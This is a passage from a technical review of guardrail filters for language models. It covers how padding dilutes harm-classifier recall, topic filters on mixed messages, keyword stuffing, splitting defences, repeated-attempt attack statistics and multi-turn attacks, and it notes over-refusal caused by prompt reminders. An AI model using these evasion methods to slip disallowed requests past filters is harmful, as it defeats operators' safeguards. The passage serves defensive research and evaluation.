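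Bosco and Srinivasan regard the detector as the part of their system that an attacker can still target. An attack adapted to the system lowered the detector's scores, and the attack success rate on one model rose from 5% to 12%, according to the judge they trust most. Better pooling can only pick out a high score that some part of the input still has, so it can't help if an attack lowers the score of every part.

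### Classifiers that read the whole text

Many input classifiers have no explicit pooling step over sentences or tokens. They are transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, and they read the whole message before they give a verdict. Averaging still takes place inside them. A transformer passes information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. At the position where the verdict forms, each attention unit (or "head") computes

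*o* = α₁*v*₁ + … + αₙ*v*ₙ, where αⱼ = exp(*z*ⱼ) / (exp(*z*₁) + … + exp(*z*ₙ)).

Here *v*ⱼ is the information from token *j*, and *z*ⱼ is the relevance the head assigns to it. The weights αⱼ sum to 1, as in the score-weighted mean. Each extra token adds a positive term to the denominator, so the weights of the existing tokens fall if their relevance values stay the same.

This arithmetic doesn't mean that the classifier's verdict must change. An attention head can give irrelevant tokens so little weight that thousands of them hardly affect its output. Extra text also alters the relevance values, and later layers can amplify a faint signal. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much the extra text degrades a given classifier's performance.

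Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) ran one of the first systematic tests, reported in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, they drew harmful and harmless sentences at random from one of three collections of social media posts or Wikipedia comments, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments. They numbered the sentences and asked the model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. They ran every setting 128 times with different sentences.

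To isolate dilution, they fixed the number of harmful sentences and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200. Recall and precision both fell in all three models as the harmless text grew. The fall in precision is weaker evidence of dilution, because more harmless sentences create more opportunities for false alarms even if a model judges each sentence as well as before. That doesn't explain the fall in recall, since the number of harmful sentences stayed the same.

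The models estimated the number of harmful sentences fairly well, even when they picked the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list of sentences provides enough evidence to estimate the amount of harm well, but too little to locate it. In a separate experiment, the models best balanced their performance on harmful and harmless sentences when about a quarter of the prompt was harmful, and did worse when the share was very low or as high as half.

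These results may understate how well a filter would perform, because the dilution prompts contained between 10 and 100 harmful sentences, and a filter that follows the exclusion test needs to find only one of them to block the message. It loses that advantage when a message contains a single disallowed request. The prompts were also random collections of sentences, unlike the connected text of a real message, and it is unclear whether that made the task easier or harder.

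In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) came closer to how a real filter works by asking for one verdict on the whole text. They took harmful and harmless samples from 17 public test collections and surrounded each with Wikipedia passages, for a total length of 256 to 32,768 words. They tested 15 harm classifiers, counting strict and lenient settings of the same model separately.

Average recall fell from 73% on the shortest texts to 23% on the longest. Recall for Meta's Llama Guard 3 fell from 66% to 15%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had a much smaller drop, from 84% to 69%. The share of harmless texts that the classifiers passed hardly changed on average. Some of the misses at the greatest length occurred because a few classifiers often produced output without a usable verdict. The decline wasn't entirely steady, since recall for one of NVIDIA's classifiers rose from 17% at 4,096 words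 to 25% at 32,768.

Longer texts could also be harder to classify just because they are long. To check, Chen and colleagues repeated each harmful sample until it filled the whole text, which adds length without dilution. Recall then fell by 18 points, compared with 51 in the diluted versions. Length alone may thus account for about a third of the loss, and dilution for most of the rest.

Position mattered in both studies. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's models detected harmful sentences most reliably near the beginning of a text and least reliably near the end, while Chen and colleagues found that classifiers did better at either end than in the middle.

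Chen and colleagues repeated the test with real conversations between people and chatbots as the surrounding text, because Wikipedia articles are unusual padding for a chat message. For six of the classifiers, average recall fell from 69% at 256 words to 59% at 512 and 27% at 32,768. These averages come from only about 50 harmful samples at each length, but they suggest that a few hundred words of ordinary conversation can lower recall. Neither version of the test included texts shorter than 256 words, so both are poor evidence about a thirty-word message, where an unclear rule may well cause more errors than dilution does.

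### How far attention explains the misses

Chen and colleagues then measured how much attention the harmful passage received in the same six classifiers, at the position where the verdict forms. As the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, that attention fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level. The classifiers also favored "unsafe" over "safe" by a smaller margin, and recall fell too. These declines were not consistent when the researchers filled the text with copies of the harmful passage.

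The texts had become 128 times as long, so the harmful passage's share of the words fell far more than the attention it received. The classifiers gave extra weight to that passage, as a score-weighted mean would, but not enough.

The three quantities were also correlated after the researchers corrected for length. The partial correlation was 0.65 between attention and the preference for "unsafe", and 0.83 between that preference and recall. Chen and colleagues say this is "not strict causality", because another factor could influence all three.

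An experiment that changed what the classifiers saw came closer to testing causation. When they saw only the harmful passage, recall on texts of 8,192 words or more rose from 48% to 70%. When they saw an equal amount of the harmless text instead, they still answered "unsafe" 24% of the time. Some of the correct "unsafe" answers on long texts may therefore have been given without detecting the harmful passage.

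In another experiment, the researchers identified the 5% of attention heads that focus most consistently on the harmful passage and multiplied their attention to it by eight. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads didn't help. So attention affects the classifier's decision, but strengthening it in these heads raised recall by less than a third as much as removing the surrounding text did. Attention weights must compete with one another, and there is good evidence that harmless text lowers recall in many classifiers, but the idea that this competition causes most of the misses is still a conjecture.

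Another plausible cause is that most harm classifiers are trained on short texts, so any long text is unlike their training data. The Gemini results fit this explanation, since training the attention-weighted probe on long prompts cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1%. The results also show that some models can detect attacks about as well in long prompts as in short ones. When Kramár and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash written instructions for judging whole prompts, it missed 8.6% of the short attacks and 6.1% of the long ones. The smaller Flash Lite missed 11.4% of the short attacks and 55.4% of the long ones.

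### Splitting the text

The obvious remedy is to have the classifier judge the disallowed part separately from the harmless text. Chen and colleagues divided long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words, ran the classifier on each piece and blocked the whole text if any piece looked unsafe. HaloGuard's developers propose a similar method for very long inputs. This method again takes the maximum across the pieces, but uses yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores.

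Splitting texts into pieces, with the size chosen according to each text's length, raised the average F1 of six classifiers from 65% to 82%. It also raised the false-block rate from 17% to 29%, and on the longest texts the classifiers had to process almost three times as many tokens. On 256-word texts, this method scored 85%, compared with 83% without splitting, partly because it could leave a text whole. Cutting every text into pieces of one fixed size gave slightly lower scores at that length than not splitting, whichever size the researchers chose.

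The classifiers blocked a larger share of harmless texts as the number of pieces increased, as expected when a text's score is the highest score among its pieces. With pieces of 128 words, they blocked 18% of harmless texts that had two pieces, 35% of those with 32 and 58% of those with 256. The increase was slower than it would have been if every piece had been equally likely to cause a false alarm, independently of the others. In that case, the rate for two pieces would imply a rate of about 96% for 32.

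This is probably because the pieces differed greatly in how likely they were to trigger a false block. The harmless samples came from safety tests and often resemble harmful requests, while the researchers had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several classifiers flagged as unsafe. Real messages don't go through this filtering, so false blocks could rise faster with the number of pieces on ordinary traffic than they did here.

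Ghorbanpour and Fraser's figures for Llama 3 show how badly taking the maximum sentence score works when the classifier is poor at judging single sentences. Given toxic and harmless comments one at a time, Llama 3 caught 98% of the toxic ones, but only 28% of the comments it flagged were toxic. That implies it wrongly flagged about 30% of the harmless comments. If the errors were independent, a filter that blocked a message whenever Llama 3 flagged any one sentence would block about 97% of harmless ten-sentence messages.

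Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the text whole and sharpening the weights in a small set of attention heads, which has the same effect as raising β in the score-weighted mean. The average F1 rose to 76% and the false-block rate to 22%, so this method recovered less than splitting but blocked fewer legitimate texts. It also requires access to the classifier's internals, which customers who rent one through a vendor's interface usually don't have.

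Splitting also has a drawback that no choice of threshold can correct, because some sentences make sense only beside others. Whether "Now do the same for the other one" is allowed depends on what came before it. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) criticises most earlier sentence-level detectors for judging each sentence in isolation. The detector it proposes looks for malicious instructions in text such as software tool output. It still gives a separate verdict on every sentence, but bases each verdict on a representation that includes the user's question and the surrounding text. For training, the developers insert malicious sentences at random points in harmless documents so that the detector can't learn to rely on their position.

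A detector of this kind doesn't average the verdicts, and it can still interpret a sentence that depends on its neighbours. But the surrounding text now affects every sentence's score, so a milder form of dilution could still occur within the representation. A developer would have to test for this by scoring the same disallowed sentence with increasing amounts of allowed text around it.

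## How well topic filters handle mixed messages

The bank customer's message about a fee and a poem is 16 words long, far shorter than the texts in which researchers have measured dilution. The most direct evidence on short mixed messages comes from *Persona Guardrail*, in which engineers at Uber tested their own topic filter on 180 such messages and found that it blocked 166.

### Uber's allowlist

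Uber's filter is a general-purpose language model that reads an allowlist together with each message and outputs a single token, for "allow" or "block". The engineers draft the allowlist by having another model infer what people may ask the assistant to do from its code, tools and product requirements. At first, the filter runs on live traffic without blocking anything, so the engineers can add legitimate requests the list missed.

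Customers have to wait for the filter's decision, so the engineers wanted 90% of calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Only two of the five models they compared had a median time below 100 milliseconds. The smaller of the two, Qwen2.5-3B, approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate messages, so the engineers chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved at least 99%.

To test the filter, the engineers built PAGE, a collection of 2,180 messages for four assistants that handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. It contains 1,004 legitimate messages, 500 hostile ones, 496 off-topic ones and the 180 mixed ones. Some come from AgentDojo, an existing benchmark for AI agents, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote many of the others. Claude refused to write attacks, so the engineers produced most of those from templates. They also made 288 off-topic messages by sending legitimate requests to the wrong assistant, such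 as a flight booking to the banking assistant. These are harder to catch than trivia questions because they read like real tasks. PAGE includes assistants' replies as well as users' messages, since Uber checks both.

The engineers compared five versions of the filter on the 2,000 messages that were not mixed:

| What the filter works from | Off-topic messages blocked | Hostile messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
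|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the assistant | 57.3% | 92.6% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 83.3% | 96.8% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist after one refinement | 93.5% | 97.0% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist alone | 14.5% | 87.2% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 96.8% | 99.2% | 8.2% |

The blocklist alone did badly on off-topic messages because nobody can list every subject that a bank's assistant should avoid. The allowlist did much better and improved further after the engineers studied its errors and reworded entries that were too broad or unclear.

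The refined list was first scored on the same messages that had guided its rewording, which could have inflated its score. But when PAGE was split in two and the list was refined on one half and scored on the other, it still blocked 93.6% of off-topic messages. The original list had blocked 81.5% in the half used for refining.

Another problem with the comparison, and one that is harder to remove, is that the engineers labelled the messages using the same allowlist that the filter reads. If the list omits something that customers legitimately want, the filter and the label will both be wrong, and the score won't reflect the error. The labels also give the allowlist an advantage over the general description, because a filter that reads only the description has to infer rules that the allowlist spells out. But a filter in real use has the same disadvantage if its operator writes only a vague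 description, so the gain from the allowlist is probably real.

The engineers conclude that a blocklist adds nothing useful to an allowlist. On PAGE, adding one cut false approvals from 47 to 20 but raised false blocks from 36 to 82. The results would look worse in ordinary traffic, where fewer messages deserve blocking than the half in this test. If 100 of a bank's 1,000 daily messages deserved blocking, the blocklist would stop about three more of them and reject about 41 more legitimate ones. That isn't worthwhile for a bank worried about requests for poems, but it might be for an assistant that can send money to strangers.

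### The 180 mixed messages

A program made the mixed messages by adding an off-topic request to some legitimate messages and a hostile request to others. The mixed messages had a median length of 37 words, compared with 17 for the legitimate ones, and the longest had 152.

Only the refined allowlist was tried on these messages. It blocked 92.2% of them and passed the other 14. The engineers then scored the same decisions under both possible policies:

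| Label for mixed messages | Accuracy | False-block rate | False-approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the test | 95.9% | 3.6% | 4.7% |
| Should block | 95.6% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Should pass | 88.6% | 17.1% | 4.7% |

The filter is the same in the last two rows. It follows the exclusion test on most mixed messages, so it looks much worse when scored against an answer key based on the presence test. PAGE's totals use that key, so their 1,184 allowed messages include the 180 mixed ones as well as the 1,004 legitimate ones. Someone who ran the filter against those labels could easily conclude that it turns away one legitimate message in six.

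Uber's filter blocked more than nine in ten mixed messages, even though it gives one label to the whole message, as most topic filters do. This result counts against the claim that every topic filter fails on mixed messages. A developer can reach that rate with an ordinary open-weight model and a carefully written list.

It is less clear whether mixing made the filter worse. The filter passed 7.8% of the mixed messages and 4.7% of the disallowed messages that weren't mixed. With only 180 mixed messages, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. If the two rates were equal, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The real uncertainty is larger, because messages built from the same templates resemble one another and provide less information than 180 independent ones.

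The comparison also depends on which kind of disallowed request the program attached. When disallowed requests arrived alone, the filter missed 6.5% of the off-topic ones and 3.0% of the hostile ones. If most of the attached requests were off topic, the 7.8% miss rate for mixed messages is only slightly higher, but if most were hostile, the rate more than doubled. *Persona Guardrail* doesn't give separate figures for the two kinds. It also doesn't separate users' messages from assistants' replies, so the 92.2% detection rate may not measure input filtering alone.

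We also don't know why the filter follows the exclusion test. The engineers describe the allowlist version as one that admits a message "only when it matches an allowed intent", which a model could easily interpret as the presence test. Uber keeps the production prompt secret, and it may contain an explicit rule about mixed messages. The model may also treat a disallowed request, especially a hostile one, as enough reason to block. Testing the mixed messages on the other four versions would have helped. For example, if the general description had done just as well, the allowlist could not be the explanation.

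Real customers may also write mixed messages that are harder for the filter to handle than those a program makes by joining two requests. They might mention the second request in passing, or make it depend on the first. An attacker could revise a mixed message after each refusal. Uber tested attackers who could try again, but not with this set.

Uber reports a false-block rate below 1% and a false-approval rate below 2% in production, but it doesn't state how many messages these rates are based on or how many of those were mixed. The rates can also vary a lot between tests. In the trials Uber used to choose a model, the one it picked approved 15% of a set of generic attacks, five times the share of hostile messages it approved in PAGE.

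### What the guarded model refuses by itself

If a filter lets the fee question and the poem through, the guarded model may still decline to write the poem. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well models keep to an assigned job without a filter. They gave each model 21 jobs, such as bank helper or medical scheduler, with a system prompt that listed what it could and couldn't do. They then asked it 3,351 exam questions unrelated to the job. In a second round, they asked versions that another model had reworded to look relevant to the job while keeping the content.

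Twelve open-weight models in the main comparison refused about 70% of the direct questions on average, but only 26% of the reworded ones. Among the best commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused over 99% of both kinds and Claude Opus 4.1 about 95%, and both still accepted most legitimate questions. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator who uses a current one would need to test it separately.

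Lei and colleagues also tried two remedies that need no training. Each adds an instruction after the user's text. The first asks the model to restate the question in its shortest form before responding, and the second sends it back to the system prompt. The table gives their results for four models in English:

| Model and remedy | Legitimate questions accepted | Direct off-topic questions refused | Reworded off-topic questions refused |
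|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B), none | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3, restating | 91.4% | 96.5% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.3, reminder | 98.3% | 98.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen-3 (30B), none | 84.6% | 81.9% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3, restating | 88.6% | 82.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen-3, reminder | 86.2% | 99.8% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3 (27B), none | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Gemma-3, restating | 92.7% | 63.8% | 19.5% |
| Gemma-3, reminder | 37.1% | 97.4% | 69.3% |
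| GPT-5, none | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5, restating | 98.4% | 98.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5, reminder | 98.2% | 99.3% | 73.4% |

The reminder improves Llama-3.3 with almost no downside, but it makes Gemma-3 reject almost two in three legitimate questions. The effect also varies by language. With the same reminder, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model accepted slightly more legitimate questions in English, but its acceptance rate fell from 75% to 30% in Chinese and from 67% to 19% in Hindi. An operator would have to test the reminder on its own model, in every language its customers use.

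None of these tests used mixed messages. The reworded questions are disguised requests. The direct questions are closer to the customer's plain request for a poem, but they had no allowed question beside them. The restating remedy could even cause a new problem with mixed messages, since a model that reduces two requests to one might drop either of them.

With some models, a mixed message that gets past the filter may also make the rest of the conversation harder to keep on topic. In one experiment, Lei and colleagues gave an HR assistant a reworded off-topic question that the model was likely to accept, and then asked it a direct one. Llama-3.3 refused only 53% of the direct questions after accepting a reworded one, down from 99.6% before. The refusal rate of Mistral's model barely changed.

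### Keyword stuffing

Some off-topic messages use the service's vocabulary without making an allowed request, which is called keyword stuffing. In *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026) studied keyword stuffing for a Japanese system that answers legal questions about export controls. They wanted a cheap filter that would stop people from using the system's language model for free.

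Researchers compared two filters that work on embeddings. One was a support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary between allowed and disallowed examples. The other averaged the embeddings of 86 in-scope questions and blocked any message whose embedding was too far from that average. To test the filters, the researchers put one to five random export-control terms in front of disallowed questions.

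On the larger test set (336 questions), the support vector machine with the strongest embedding model blocked 98% of the questions with one added term and 51% of those with five. The averaging filter with the same embedding model blocked between 99% and 100%, however many terms were added. It did much worse with the other four embedding models. With one of them, it blocked 55% of the questions with one added term and 9% of those with five.

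Rzepka and colleagues suggest that the strong embedding model makes the average act as a purity filter, in which any extra text moves a message away from the centre. If so, a legitimate question that names several regulated goods might move away too. The result is encouraging, but it isn't yet a reason to prefer the averaging filter, because they don't report how many legitimate questions either filter blocks, and a filter that blocked everything would also score 100%.

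Results on stuffed messages also can't settle how these filters treat mixed messages. A stuffed message adds a few loose terms from the allowed topic to a disallowed question. Those terms are not a request, so the message contains only the disallowed question, and both the presence test and the exclusion test would block it. A filter that passes such a message has responded to vocabulary instead of to what the person asks for. That filter will probably do badly on mixed messages too, because a real question about export controls contains the same vocabulary.

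### Writing the exclusion test down

The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the filter's instructions telling it to block a message if the user asks for anything outside the list, even if the rest is allowed. This makes clear which rule the operator wants. It needs no new data and hardly any computing time. In Uber's system, the instructions and policy make up about 93% of the text the filter processes, and the server reuses its work on them from one message to the next.

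The written rule may produce more false blocks if the model flags harmless background detail, such as a mention of a daughter who studies music in Toronto. Adding an example of such detail to the instructions might help.

Wording can make a large difference. When Uber changed only the text of its allowlist, the share of off-topic messages its filter blocked rose by ten percentage points. But that didn't test the exclusion sentence itself. A direct test would run one filter with and without the sentence, on mixed messages and on messages with two allowed requests. Without the second group, a filter could do well by blocking every message that asks for two things. To get an interval half as wide as the one around Uber's 7.8%, an operator would need about 720 mixed messages, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of messages.

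The repair suits filters that follow instructions. The GovTech classifier that Chua and colleagues trained also takes the assistant's system prompt as input, so a developer could add the sentence there. But the sentence would probably have little effect unless the classifier had been trained to act on such sentences.

### Splitting the message

A service can also split the message and block all of it if any part fails the filter. *Prompt Overflow* (2026) describes this as a standard approach for long inputs, but warns that it can miss a request whose meaning is spread over several segments.

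Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) evaluated four external safeguards in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* and found that detection rates fell by at least 0.25 when longer harmless text surrounded the harmful text. Separating the harmful text from the harmless text should recover some of that loss, as it did for the harm classifiers in the earlier tests by Chen and colleagues.

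Judging each sentence separately works less well for topic filters than for harm classifiers, because a sentence from an on-topic message is often off topic by itself, while sentences from harmless messages are usually harmless by themselves. For example, a bank customer might write "My daughter has just moved to Toronto to study music" before asking about a transfer. A topic filter that judged each sentence separately would block many ordinary customers. The service has to split the message by request instead and attach the relevant background to each one. This requires a language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

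Uber's figures give a rough idea of how much a perfect splitter could help. Its filter passes 6.5% of off-topic requests and blocks 3.6% of legitimate ones. A message with one of each would get through only if the filter missed the off-topic request and accepted the legitimate one, which would happen about 6.3% of the time if the errors were independent. That is slightly better than the 7.8% for whole messages, but given the uncertainty it may be no improvement. With hostile requests, the figure would be about 2.9%. Splitting would also give the filter two chances to wrongly block a customer who asks two legitimate questions, and about 7% of such messages would be blocked. An operator whose filter already blocks most mixed messages can therefore expect little benefit from splitting, but it would help much more if the filter follows the presence test.

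The running costs depend on the hardware. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) proposes a defence of this kind. If a text has *k* segments, the service can judge *w* of them at once, and each takes time *T*, the analysis takes roughly

*kT* / min(*w*, *k*).

Judging four segments one after another takes four times as long as judging one, but judging them in parallel takes no longer. The operator pays for four calls either way. The defence also counts a segment as safe when it cannot parse the model's verdict. A filter meant to enforce the exclusion test would be safer if it retried or blocked instead.

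Splitting a message into requests also misses disallowed material that isn't itself a request. Chu and colleagues studied harmless tasks, such as translation, applied to harmful texts supplied by the user. When the task was translation, just over half of the harmful texts led to a harmful response, averaged over nine models. "Translate this document" is a single request that a translation service allows, so the service also has to check the document to catch harmful text.

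Any filter can apply the exclusion test only to the text it processes. Chua and colleagues cut texts to about 1,000 tokens in their experiments with the bi-encoder. Uber rejects prompts above 4,096 tokens without classifying them, which affects 2.1% of its traffic. Rejection is safer than truncation, but it also blocks some people who have a good reason to write long prompts.

### Several labels and an override

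A classifier that scores each label separately, as JurEE can, may detect both requests in a mixed message without splitting it. A fixed rule can then block the message whenever the off-topic label applies, however high the banking score is.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a harm classifier built along these lines. The classifier reads the label names together with the text and scores every label in one pass. The labels include "safe" and "unsafe", 14 categories of harm, 11 types of attack and a "benign" label for the last two groups. Each harm category applies if its score is at least 0.5, regardless of the other scores. If the classifier assigns any category except "benign", a rule changes a "safe" verdict to "unsafe". A text labelled both benign and harmful therefore counts as unsafe, as the exclusion test requires.

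The extra labels cost little time. With 0.3 billion parameters, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds on a short text, compared with 426 for an 8-billion-parameter classifier that writes out its verdict as text. They do cost some accuracy on borderline messages, because an override can only add blocks. Zaratiana and colleagues measured the effect on five collections of prompts:

| Rule | Average F1 | F1 on SimpleSafetyTests | F1 on OpenAI Moderation |
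|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe verdict alone | 87.0 | 93.4 | 73.0 |
| With the harm override | 87.7 | 97.7 | 69.0 |
| With the attack override | 87.2 | 95.6 | 70.3 |
| With both | 87.3 | 98.7 | 66.9 |

The overrides improved results on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly harmful requests, but worsened them on OpenAI Moderation, which has more ambiguous requests. The average gain from the harm override is only 0.7 points, and adding the second override reduced it. An operator who freely adds labels to close gaps may end up with a worse filter.

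None of these collections specifically tests mixed messages, and GLiGuard is not a topic filter. GLiGuard can give a message more than one label, but it still has to score both labels highly when both apply. It may not do so if nearly all its training examples were either entirely benign or entirely harmful, since it could then learn that one label rules out the other.

### Mixed examples in training

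Developers can train the classifier to favor one rule over the other by including mixed messages in the training data with the label they want.

Examples of mixed messages are easy to make. A developer could add them to the edge cases that Chua and colleagues asked a language model to cover, or combine existing messages. A program can form 62,500 mixed pairs from 250 allowed and 250 disallowed requests, about as many requests as Lakara and colleagues used at JPMorgan Chase. Because the pairs would reuse the same 500 requests, they would teach the classifier about combinations but very little about new subjects. Developers could find more natural examples in conversations that people have already labelled, such as the hospital robot corpus, which allowed several labels per utterance before Castillo-López and colleagues reduced it to one.

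The main danger is that the classifier learns a shortcut. In PAGE, the median mixed message is more than twice as long as the median legitimate one. A classifier trained on those messages could score well by blocking long messages, or any message with the phrase that joins the two requests. Adding training messages of similar length that join two allowed requests remedies this. The same 250 allowed requests can be combined into 31,125 such pairs. The harmless counterparts in *HaloGuard 1.0* serve the same purpose.

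Rzepka and colleagues propose training on stuffed messages but leave it for future work. In the closest measured result, from Google DeepMind, adding long prompts to a probe's training data eliminated nearly all its misses on long attacks. That makes the approach promising, but the result concerns long prompts and a probe that was not a topic filter. To test the approach on a topic filter, a developer could train the filter on mixed messages about some subjects, then test it on mixed messages about other subjects, written by people who had not seen the training templates.

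## Why high accuracy does not make a filter secure

Suppose the bank retrains its filter on mixed messages, and in a new test the filter passes only 2% of the disallowed ones. This average over the test messages is a fair guide to how the filter will treat customers who write similar messages, but someone who wants to get past the filter can look for the messages it gets wrong.

### Average error and chosen inputs

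The share of disallowed messages that score below the threshold is the useful measure of a filter on ordinary traffic, but a determined person needs only one such message that doesn't take too long to find. If a filter passes one disallowed message in 10,000, someone who knows that message can get past it every time.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, put this as a simple bound. Suppose that a share *a* of all uses comes from an adversary, who gets something forbidden past the safeguard with probability *q*, and that each success costs at least *L*. If no use has a negative cost, the expected loss per use is at least

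*a* × *q* × *L*,

however low the average error on ordinary traffic is. With one adversarial use in 10,000, a 50% success rate and a loss of $10,000, a service loses at least $500,000 over a million uses. If the adversary only wants a poem that costs the bank one cent to generate, the bound is 50 cents.

### What happens over many attempts

If each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts passes is

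1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If a filter passes 2% of disallowed messages, someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. To keep that chance below 1%, the filter would have to pass no more than about one disallowed message in 5,000.

Real attempts are not independent. A filter normally gives the same message the same score every time, so sending one message 50 times is no better than sending it once. Different wordings of one request also tend to succeed or fail together, because some requests are easier to get through than others. In the extreme case where 2 requests in 100 always pass and the other 98 never do, the average success rate is 2% after 50 attempts, the same as after one.

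Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large *N*, the average success rate is then approximately

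1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The table applies their model to an average chance of 2% and adds the two extremes.

| How the chance varies between requests | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every request | 2% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.4, β = 19.6 | 2% | 40% | 80% |
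| 2 in 100 always pass, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average chance of success per attempt, variation between requests can only lower the success rate over repeated attempts, because the easy requests get through early and the hard ones remain. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) cites two earlier studies that found this slow progress, one on maths problems and one on attacks. In both, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. If every problem or request had been equally hard, it would have fallen exponentially, which is much faster.

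Ranking attacks by their single-attempt scores can even put them in the wrong order. In one test by Feng and colleagues, the attack that did worse on the first attempt had the higher success rate by the fifteenth. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They attacked language models directly, so their figures don't apply to input classifiers, but an operator could use the same prediction method on a filter.

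Learning, however, raises the success rate, because each block gives the sender information they can use to improve the next attempt. If the chance of success is 2% for each of the first ten attempts and 5% for each of the next forty, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 90%. People also copy one another, so attempts should be counted across everyone who shares what they find. Someone who only wants free use of the bank's model can also drop a blocked request and try a different one, which makes the attempts closer to independent.

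The 64% is therefore probably too high for a customer who rephrases the same request a few times and too low for someone who studies the filter.

### The price of a lower threshold

If an operator lowered the threshold until hardly anything disallowed got through, most of the extra blocks would fall on legitimate customers, because they send nearly all the messages. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) warn in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that even a modest false-block rate can make a safeguard unusable for this reason.

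Take a million messages, of which 0.1% are disallowed, and a filter that catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed messages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate messages | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The filter is 99.0% accurate, but only 8.7% of the messages it blocks are disallowed. A filter that blocked nothing would be 99.9% accurate. For even half of its blocks to be correct, the original filter would have to block less than 0.1% of legitimate messages.

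Now suppose that 40 of the 50 missed messages are mixed, and that a lower threshold would catch all 40 but double the false-block rate to 2%. The bank would block another 9,990 legitimate messages, about 250 for each mixed message it catches. As with Uber's blocklist, whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the missed messages could do.

At its current threshold, this filter passes 5% of disallowed messages, so the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts gets through is about 92%.

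### Two gaps that better training may not close

More training data can lower both error rates at once. The filter's size and how much of the conversation it reads cause two other weaknesses.

A filter is usually much smaller than the model it guards, so the model may be able to interpret text that the filter can't. In the Google DeepMind tests described earlier, the smaller of two Gemini models, used as a classifier with written instructions, missed about nine times as many long attacks as the larger one. Amer and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical result by Ball, Gluch and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient filters may not exist even where exact ones do.

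Reading the guarded model's own activations, as the Gemini probes do, might close this gap, because a large model may represent more about a request than a small classifier can extract from the text. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open-weight models with 38 ways of reading the activations. They used harmful and harmless requests reworded to differ from the training examples.

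When the probes read the model's activations at the end of the user's request, they detected harm about as well as small classifiers trained on the same examples using only text embeddings. Latent Guard, an earlier monitor of this type, did worse in every model than a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs. Readings taken just before the reply did better, but they largely followed the model's own decision to refuse. A monitor that relies on them therefore tends to miss the harmful requests that the model is willing to answer, which are the ones it most needs to catch. None of the 15 models had more than 32 billion parameters, so a larger model's activations might still contain more information about harm.

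An input classifier that reads one message at a time also can't detect a task that a person spreads over several. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests of 15 proprietary models at Cisco. Depending on the model, 2% to 65% of single-message attacks succeeded, compared with 8% to 88% of attacks over several turns. Three of the models resisted the longer attacks better than the single-message ones, and the tests did not include the content filters of finished products, so the result is mainly a reason to test both kinds of attack.

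A topic filter needs to read some of the earlier conversation, because "And to Mexico?" is a banking question only after a question about transfers. An operator can let the filter read the whole conversation, but as allowed requests accumulate, a disallowed one in the latest message makes up less of the text, and the filter may miss it.

### Vassilev's proof

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every forbidden prompt. Apostol Vassilev is a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent, finite set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It runs as follows:

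1. Guardrails are computations. Vassilev represents them by a checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the program can verify the proof.
2. Prompts can have any length, so there are infinitely many of them.
3. Infinitely many prompts are forbidden. If the number were finite, one forbidden prompt would be the longest. Adding a harmless sentence about the weather would give a longer prompt that is still forbidden, which is a contradiction.
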